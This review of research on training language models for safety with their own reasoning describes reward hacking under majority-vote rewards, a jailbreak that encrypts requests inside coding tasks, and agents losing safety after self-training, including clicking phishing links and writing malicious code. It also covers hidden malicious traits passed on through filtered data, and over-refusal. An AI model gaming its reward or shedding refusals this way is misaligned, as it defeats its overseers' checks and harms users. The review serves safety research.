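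The full method still adds 9 points for one model and 12 for the other, and the trained models no longer need the rules in the prompt. Much of this gain comes from one attack, CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and puts it inside a programming task. The distilled model responded safely to 72.8% of these requests with the rules in the prompt and 89.9% after training. For Qwen3, the figures were 50.3% and 94.8%.

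Average scores on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and science changed by half a point or less. The average over-refusal rate on two sets of harmless prompts fell from 12.9% to 11.6% for the distilled model but rose from 6% to 14.1% for Qwen3.

Wu and colleagues ran three rounds, and safety rose in each, including in versions without the hints or the flawed openings. This is cleaner evidence for self-improvement than *STAIR* provides, because every round used the same prompts. They stopped after three partly because too much training on self-generated text can degrade a model. The skill also seems to transfer to new settings. Qwen3-14B's safety score on a test of AI agents that use software tools rose from 41.6% to 71%, although its training contained only single questions and answers.

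### Telling the model to refuse

*ThinkSafe*, also from January 2026, uses only a short instruction and a single round of generation and training. For each harmful prompt in the SafeChain dataset, the researchers tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes its own reasons for refusing. For the timetable request, it might list what the posts reveal together and who could misuse that information. The model answers harmless prompts as usual. Llama-Guard-3, a classifier from Meta, removes the responses it classifies as unsafe, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the rest, with the instruction removed from the prompts.

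They expect the model's own words to do less damage to its reasoning than a teacher's, and they make the argument precise with KL divergence. This quantity measures how far a set of target responses r is from what the model p already writes:

KL(r, p) = sum over responses of r × ln(r / p)

It is 0 if the two match, and large if the targets include many responses that the model would rarely produce. Let α be the probability that the model's response to a prompt passes the filter. For any set of targets that all pass, the researchers prove that

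KL(r, p) = −ln α + KL(r, p⁺)

where p⁺ is what remains of the model's own responses after filtering, rescaled to add up to 100%. The first term is the unavoidable cost of dropping the unsafe responses. The second is 0 only if the targets are p⁺ itself, so the model's own filtered responses are the smallest possible change.

In this made-up example, a model compiles the timetable 90% of the time.

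| Response | Model | Model, filtered | Teacher, filtered | Model told to refuse, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk of stalking and refuses | 6% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Apologises briefly | 2% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Quotes a written policy and refuses | 2% | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Compiles the timetable | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the model | 0 | 2.30 | 3.16 | 2.42 |

The teacher's refusals are just as safe, but they use a style the model seldom uses, and learning it adds 0.86 to the unavoidable divergence of 2.30. The instruction to refuse also shifts the model's mixture of styles, but adds only 0.12 here. That shift could be larger in other cases, so the proof that *ThinkSafe* beats a teacher holds only if the teacher adds more divergence than the instruction does, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts. On harmless prompts, the model's own filtered answers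 add no divergence.

The researchers report perplexity instead of measuring these divergences directly. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each point in a text. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on its own safety examples and 7.35 on those in STAR-1. The difference is in the expected direction, but repetitive text also has low perplexity, whoever writes it. The researchers acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee good reasoning after training.

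Researchers could also sample responses without the instruction and keep the safe ones, which would match p⁺ exactly. When the researchers tried this with Qwen3-8B, safety did not improve. But they used SafeChain's strict filter, which keeps a prompt only if all five sampled responses are safe. If the model responds safely to each prompt 10% of the time, this filter keeps one prompt in 100,000, while a filter that requires only one safe response out of five would keep 41%. The comparison shows that the strict filter fails on difficult prompts, but it leaves open whether a more lenient one would make the instruction unnecessary.

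The next table gives results before and after training. The reasoning score averages AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA.

| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% → 40.4% | 52.8% → 38.0% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0% → 44.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 43.0% → 7.5% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5% → 77.2% |
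| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 38.4% → 7.4% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 67.3% → 53.0% | 51.6% → 40.5% | 0% → 1.2% | 53.8% → 57.3% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 57.0% → 40.2% | 53.2% → 35.4% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.2% → 69.6% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 52.3% → 27.1% | 49.7% → 21.2% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7% → 67.6% |

All six models became safer, with little over-refusal and almost no loss of reasoning ability. The larger Qwen3 models improved most, while the distilled models stayed fairly unsafe. The method assumes that a model has kept safety knowledge from earlier training, and the distilled models may have less of it. Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and graded these answers, so the safety figures would be more convincing if they came from an independent judge.

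The distilled models needed the written reasoning to become safer. When the researchers removed it from the refusals in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter version was about as unsafe after training as before. The smallest Qwen3 became slightly safer without it, though its reasoning score fell by two points.

Writing all the data in advance also saves time. On Qwen3-0.6B, *ThinkSafe* took about three hours, including data generation, while reinforcement learning with GRPO took 21 hours and left the model less safe. GRPO preserved reasoning a little better, scoring 45.7% compared with 44% for *ThinkSafe*. The researchers ran this comparison only on their smallest model.

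### Self-written and teacher-written reasoning

*ThinkSafe* and SafeChain use the same prompts, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for SafeChain, while in *ThinkSafe* the model being trained writes its own. *ThinkSafe* scores each method by averaging the harmful-answer rates on three benchmarks with the over-refusal rate, so lower is better. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6% before training, 29.4% after SafeChain and 4.5% after *ThinkSafe*. However, *ThinkSafe* also instructs the model to refuse when it writes the data, and DeepSeek-R1 had no such instruction. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own data without the instruction, under the same strict filter, it scored 21.3% after training. Using the model's own reasoning therefore avoided most of the increase seen with SafeChain, but the improvement over the starting score came from the instruction.

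In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each trained on safety data that the other had written under the same instruction. The Qwen model's reasoning score dropped by 22.6 points, and the DeepSeek model's reasoning also got worse. Because the two models are about the same size, the loss can't come from a teacher that is too advanced for its student. However, the DeepSeek model's safety improved more with Qwen's data than with its own. Its combined average, where lower is safer, fell by 14.3 points instead of 8. A model that is poor at safety may improve more on safety by training on a safer model's data than on its own.

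The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shows the same trade-off. After training on STAR-1's teacher-written reasoning, it gave harmful answers to 3.5% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 26.5% after *ThinkSafe*. But it also refused 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 1.6%, and scored three points lower on reasoning. Teacher-written data did not harm Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Every method tested raised that model's average reasoning score, mostly because its GPQA score rose by seven to eleven points. Even SAFEPATH's short reminder had this effect, so who wrote the data can't explain the gain.

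Wu and colleagues tested three much larger models as teachers, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Kimi K2 Thinking, with the same rules, prompts and filter. After training on the teachers' examples, the distilled DeepSeek model responded safely to between 87.4% and 92.9% of jailbreaks, slightly below the full self-taught method's 93.6%. Wu and colleagues present this as a success for self-teaching, and it is impressive that a 14-billion-parameter model can do without such teachers. But the teachers apparently wrote their examples without flawed openings, hints or a second round, so it is fairer to compare their data with the model's own reasoning under the rules alone. That version reached 81.1%, less than with any of the teachers. For Qwen3-14B, it reached 87.4%, while the teachers' data gave between 87.2% and 91.5%. The way Wu and colleagues elicited the reasoning therefore mattered more than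 which model wrote it. Nobody has yet given a teacher the same flawed openings and hints.

### What each loop takes from outside

None of these models teaches itself from nothing.

| | *STaR* | *STAIR* | *STAR-S* | *ThinkSafe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Existing question sets | Public sets of harmful, general and jailbreak prompts | WildJailbreak and general requests | SafeChain's prompts |
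| Rules or instructions | None | Instructions for rating answers | Ten rules, plus a hint after failures | An instruction to refuse harmful prompts |
| Judge | Answer key | The model itself | WildGuard | Llama-Guard-3 |
| First examples of reasoning | About ten | Just under 20,000, by GPT-4o | None | None |

The two empty cells in the last row are slightly misleading. *STAR-S* and *ThinkSafe* need no initial examples because their models could already reason at length, and the distilled models had learned this by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

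*STAR-S* and *ThinkSafe* also need each prompt to be labelled harmful or harmless in advance. If a dataset labelled the request for the neighbour's timetable harmless, *STAR-S* would discard the model's refusals of it. *ThinkSafe* would have the model answer as usual and train it on the finished timetable unless Llama-Guard-3 flagged it as unsafe. *STAIR* rates each answer without such a label, so the model could still learn to refuse, but only if it rated its own timetable as unsafe.

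## The risks of self-generated reasoning data

If a model compiles the neighbour's timetable because its reasoning identifies no problem with doing so, it will probably also rate the timetable as acceptable. Training then reinforces the mistake, and the next round starts from a model that makes it more often. Researchers have seen some failures of self-generated data in safety training, but much of the evidence comes from mathematics, coding and artificial preferences for animals, and it may not apply to safety training.

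### Judges that miss what the writer missed

The reward in *STAIR*, S × (H + 2), ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one only if the model gets the sign of S right. In the earlier made-up ratings, a bare refusal received a reward of 1.35. If the model wrongly gives a safety score of 0.7 to a detailed timetable with a helpfulness of 0.9, the timetable receives 0.7 × 2.9 = 2.03, which is more than the refusal. A vague timetable with the same wrong safety score and a helpfulness of −0.5 would receive only 1.05. So when the sign is wrong, the search also favours the version that would help a stalker most.

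The main text of *STAIR* does not report how often the model's safety ratings are right. In the closest measurement, by Miao and colleagues, a distilled DeepSeek model missed more than half of the disguised risks when it reviewed its own reasoning. GPT-4o's independent grades rose in every round of *STAIR*, so the ratings must have been right often enough to help against the jailbreaks tested. The model could still be wrong about every request in some categories.

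A separate classifier makes mistakes too. If u is the share of answers that are unsafe before filtering, c is the share of unsafe answers that the filter removes, and f is the share of safe answers that it removes by mistake, then

unsafe share of the kept data = u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

The error rates in the next table are invented, but they show how much depends on the prompts.

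| Prompts | Unsafe before filtering | Unsafe answers removed | Safe answers removed | Unsafe after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 90% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Hard | 60% | 50% | 5% | 44% |
| Hard, but the model is told to refuse | 5% | 50% | 5% | 2.7% |

Of every 100 answers to the hard prompts, 30 unsafe ones and 38 safe ones are kept. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, about 22% of the kept data would be unsafe. Nearly all of that would come from the hard prompts, which are the disguised requests that the training is supposed to help with.

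A second filter of the same quality would reduce the 44% to 29% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but it would not help if it missed the same answers. Developers therefore gain more from adding a different kind of judge than a similar one, and a few hours of human checking are most useful on the hard prompts.

The last row of the table suggests one reason *ThinkSafe* tells the model to refuse. The instruction leaves fewer unsafe answers for the filter to catch, although *ThinkSafe* acknowledges that the classifier still limits the quality of the data.

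### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*STAR-S* filters responses by whether the model refuses or complies, not by its reasons, so training can reinforce bad reasons that cause harm later. For example, if a model refuses to compile a timetable of a neighbour's week because it believes that copying dates from social media breaks copyright, training teaches it a rule that would also stop it from listing the dates of a school play. The model might then describe the neighbour's week in its own words, since that would not involve copying.

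Safety training provides some evidence that answers and reasoning can diverge in this way. When Sun and colleagues applied AlphaAlign to reasoning models, the answers became safer but the reasoning became less safe. AlphaAlign uses reinforcement learning instead of a filter, but it also selects based on the final answer.

Hints add a further problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the key insight of *STaR* is that a model given the answer can rationalise, writing a plausible chain of reasoning for a problem it could not have solved. *STAR-S* gives the model the verdict when it fails to refuse, and *ThinkSafe* gives it the verdict on every harmful prompt. The model therefore learns to reach a verdict from the request alone, using reasons it wrote when it already knew the verdict. This may be riskier for safety than for arithmetic, because a model can connect almost any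 request with some harm.

So far the hints seem to do more good than harm. When Wu and colleagues left them out, the models resisted jailbreaks less well in every round. If the models had learned to find a reason to refuse anything, over-refusal should have risen sharply. It more than doubled for Qwen3-14B in *STAR-S*, but rose by less than one point for Qwen3-8B in *ThinkSafe*, where the hints were far more frequent. The model generated the harmless examples in *ThinkSafe* without any instruction, which may have kept the habit from spreading to harmless requests. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the hints on over-refusal.

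A more direct test would be to tell a model that a harmless request is harmful and ask it to refuse. If it argued as confidently against a recipe for soup as it does against the timetable, its reasons would depend on the verdict rather than the request. Developers could also remove the verdict from each chain of thought and discard the chain if a second model could not tell which verdict it supports. *SAVeR²* addresses the same problem during reinforcement learning by rewarding the reasoning itself. All of these remedies need a judge that can assess reasons, so they bring back the risk that the judge will miss some kinds of error.

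### Loss of variety

A model trained on its own output can also lose variety, as common kinds of response replace rare ones. Suppose 60% of a model's refusals quote a policy and 40% explain the particular harm, and that the filter passes 90% of the policy refusals and 60% of the explanations. After one round, explanations make up 31% of the training data. If each new model reproduces the mix it learned from, their share falls to 12% after four rounds. Both kinds of refusal are safe, so the safety score would not reflect this loss of variety.

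Researchers call the severe form of this narrowing model collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) among those who have studied it, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) among those who propose accumulating real and synthetic data as a remedy. In the refusal example, if developers kept the original mix and added an equal amount of new data in each round, explanations would make up 29% of the data after four rounds, compared with 12% if each round's data replaced the last. Keeping old data slows the narrowing a lot but can't stop it while the filter keeps favouring one kind of response.

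Wu and colleagues name model collapse as a limitation of *STAR-S*. To reduce the risk, they run only a few rounds, fine-tune the original model each time, and mix first-round data into every later round. But they reuse only the general examples and replace the safety examples in every round. The reused data is also the model's own writing, so it protects less against collapse than human-written text would. Wu and colleagues call better ways to prevent collapse an important area for future work.

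Their results show no sign that the models collapsed, but they come from questions with one correct answer, which can't show whether a model's refusals have become more alike. A simple check would be to sample fifty refusals of the same request after each round and count the different reasons given.

Kim and colleagues also blamed narrowing for the poorer results of their heavy warm-up on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the problem is not limited to self-generated data. But when a model trains repeatedly on its own reasoning, the narrowing can compound.

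### Rewards that the model gives itself

Majority voting can replace the answer key when training a model on mathematics. The model attempts each problem many times, and every attempt that ends in the most common answer scores 1. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 attempts per problem, and compared it with the same training scored against true answers.

At first the method worked well. On two of the three training sets, accuracy on new competition problems roughly doubled and matched the best result from training with true answers. On the third set, about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level reached with true answers. It then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Because all the attempts agreed,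 they all scored 1. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets when training went on for longer.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two responses that earned full reward after Qwen2.5-3B had trained for 846 steps on science problems by majority vote. In one, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for a question about the speed of a wheel, then also answered 0.

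*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) explains the collapse with a proof that training on a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. In safety training, this would make the model less safe on the prompts that matter most, those where it usually complies with a harmful request. If a model complies with a disguised harmful request 70% of the time, most of nine attempts will comply in about 90% of cases, and the vote will usually reward compliance. If it complies with a plain request 10% of the time, the vote will nearly always reward refusal, which would make the model safer on a request it already usually refuses.

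*STAIR*, *STAR-S* and *ThinkSafe* don't use majority votes. *STAIR* is the closest to self-reward because the model being trained rates its own answers, so training changes both how it answers and how it rates. The model could drift towards a kind of answer that it always rates as safe and helpful. GPT-4o's grades suggest that this did not happen over three rounds. But *STAIR* updates the model that supplies the ratings only between rounds, whereas a majority vote changes with every training step, and the mathematics model began exploiting the loophole only after hundreds of steps. The results from three rounds are therefore weak evidence of what would happen over thirty.

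A similar failure has occurred in safety training with an outside judge. In the early TARS runs, a moderation service scored the responses, and the model fell back on very short responses and refusals until Kim and colleagues added harmless prompts. A model can therefore exploit even a fixed, independent judge if the reward has an easy solution.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies for their own collapse:

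- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of the training data, was enough to find the right moment to stop.
- **Fixing the judge.** They took the majority votes from the original model and did not update them. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was about as good.
- **Choosing easier problems.** On the easiest third of the hard set, the model improved over three passes without exploiting the reward. It reached about the same accuracy as training with true answers on the whole set.

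The first two would be easy to adopt in *STAIR*. A few hundred human-labelled requests would show when to stop, and the warmed-up model could rate the answers in every round. That model would keep its blind spots but could not become more lenient. Easier prompts are a poorer fit because a safety loop has to include disguised requests at some point, though introducing them only in the second round, as *STAIR* does, may be a reasonable compromise.

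*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline under majority voting in three other Qwen models and proposes adding a rephrased version of each question as another remedy. Agreement stayed accurate on both versions. A safety loop could similarly check whether the model rates its answer the same way when the request is reworded, since disguising a request is basically rewording it.

It is still hard to predict when training without labels will work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the question unsettled and lists studies in which such training collapsed, strengthened a model's existing preferences or lost correct answers because the majority answer was wrong. It also cites work in which models improved even with spurious rewards, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the self-reward was informative.

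### Safety lost during self-training

The loops described so far train models for safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied self-training for other purposes. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model generates coding tasks, solves them and learns from whether the code runs correctly. All the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models they tested gave unsafe responses more often after this training. When they repeated it with two of the smaller models and tested them every ten steps, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on planning tasks it had generated also became less safe.

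Another model learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had recently failed. It had previously refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but after this training it carried out the instructions and clicked the phishing links.

The training data contained nothing openly harmful, so a filter for harmful text would not have helped. But it isn't clear that the models became less safe because they wrote the data themselves. Huang and colleagues, Yong and Bach, and Zhu and colleagues all saw similar losses in safety after training on mathematics and code from other sources. Training another copy of the same model on an equal number of coding tasks written by people would test whether the source of the data matters, but Shao and colleagues' main experiments don't include this comparison.

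The damage was hard to repair afterwards. A short round of safety training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started. Yong and Bach kept a model of the same size refusing harmful requests by mixing 50 safety examples into its mathematics training. The models and tests differ, but the results suggest that the loss is easier to prevent than to reverse. Safety loops have an advantage here because every round includes safety examples.

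A model's own notes can also weaken its safety without any training. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder summarise useful strategies from its past work. With these summaries in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. An instruction to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

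Models trained for safety over repeated rounds on their own answers have mostly become more cautious. Llama's privacy score fell in the later rounds of *STAIR*, and over-refusal rose for Qwen3-14B in *STAR-S*. But training on thousands of harmful prompts would push a model in that direction even if it had not written the answers itself.

*ThinkSafe* tested one way to limit drift. On harmless prompts, it replaced ordinary imitation with a penalty for any change in the probabilities the model assigns to each next token. For Qwen3-0.6B, this improved the combined score for harmful answers and over-refusal from 29.7% to 26.4% and raised average reasoning accuracy from 44% to 45.5%. This method took less than half an hour longer. The paper reports these results only for its smallest model.

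No penalty covers everything, so developers also need to test each new version on behaviour that the loop does not reward. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests before every self-update and keeping earlier versions to return to. The privacy test in *STAIR* served this purpose, and its result would have been a reason to look more closely at the third round.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

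Filters can remove only what is visible in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model learns a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment. A developer tells a teacher model that it loves cats and has it continue lists of numbers. A filter then removes everything except three-digit numbers and separators. A student model trained on the filtered lists names cats more often as its favourite animal.

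Cloud and colleagues' theory requires the teacher and the student to start from the same parameters. Under suitable conditions, any small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's then also makes the student more like the teacher in other respects. They found no transfer between models that started from different parameters. If they are right, self-generated data is the worst case for this kind of transfer, because the teacher and the student are versions of the same model.

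In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition on small models (160 million to about a billion parameters). They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students. Pythia and OLMo are families of open models.

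| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
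| One from each family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it is much stronger when the two models are the same. In some cases the hidden signal was simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred as often as they had in the originals. This kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but at most 36% in OLMo.

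Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They attribute it to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns two small matrices A and B:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. Before training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, the Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the figure was 1% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when all the weights were trained directly. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. At rank 32, removing the system prompt used in training lowered the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%.

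Tang and colleagues disagree about LoRA, because they found transfer after full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter model. The two groups used models of very different sizes, so both results may be correct. The dispute matters less for the safety loops, since *STAR-S* and *ThinkSafe* both use LoRA, and *ThinkSafe* uses rank 32. However, *ThinkSafe* may be less exposed to the effect because it changes only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, while Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

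A model could also pass traits on to itself through the data it writes. In *ThinkSafe*, an untouched copy of the student writes all the data, so the only new trait is the one the instruction adds, a tendency to see requests as harmful. In *STAR-S*, the model trained in the first round writes the data for the second. Any odd habit that model picked up in training could pass to the original model through the new data, even if the filter removed every visible trace. In that case, restarting from the original model would not remove the habit. This is plausible given the animal experiments, but the main results for both methods include no test for it.

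The trait can also be harmful. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) examines data from a teacher that tends to give malicious responses, and finds that five tokens carry about 71% of the measurable signal in an average sequence. Earlier work found that ignoring such tokens during training weakens the transfer. But the researchers located these tokens by comparing a teacher that has the trait with one that doesn't. A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for can't make this comparison, and has to test the trained model's behaviour instead.

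### Compared with teacher-written data

Having a stronger "teacher" model write the reasoning would avoid some of these risks, but not all. Teachers have blind spots too, and training Qwen3 on SafeChain's examples, which came from a DeepSeek model, made it less safe. Teachers can also pass on hidden biases. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues transferred biases between model families through a simple dataset about conciseness, and none of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases.

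| Risk | Evidence from safety-reasoning training | With a teacher's data |
|---|---|---|
| Judge misses unsafe answers | Models overlook disguised harm in review, but the effect on a loop is unknown | Remains, though teacher and judge may make different mistakes |
| Safe answers with unsound reasons | Seen when training rewarded refusal alone | Remains if the filter reads only the answer |
| Rationalising a given verdict | Plausible | Smaller if the teacher recognises the harm without a hint |
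| Loss of variety | Reported after a heavy warm-up on a teacher's data, not measured in loops | Remains, but does not compound |
| Exploiting the reward | Seen with an outside judge, plausible with self-rating | Absent when the model only imitates |
| Drift in other behaviour | More over-refusal and lower privacy scores, cause uncertain | Also more over-refusal, and sometimes worse reasoning |
| Hidden traits | Plausible | Probably weaker, but possible |

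When a model trains on its own data for one or two rounds with an outside judge, the measured harms are no larger than those of training on a teacher's data. None of these short loops damaged reasoning as much as another model's safety data did in Qwen3-1.7B. Self-generated data could become the riskier choice in a long loop, because a model that writes and judges its own data can repeat a mistake in every round, with more confidence each time. A teacher's mistakes enter the data once, and developers can find them and replace the examples.

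The two sources also combine well. A stronger model could judge reasoning that the student writes, which would keep the student's style while adding a judge that misses different errors than the student does. *STAR-S* and *ThinkSafe* already use outside classifiers, but these check for refusals or unsafe text. A judge that also examined the reasons for refusing could reject the refusal based on copyright and keep the one that mentions stalking.
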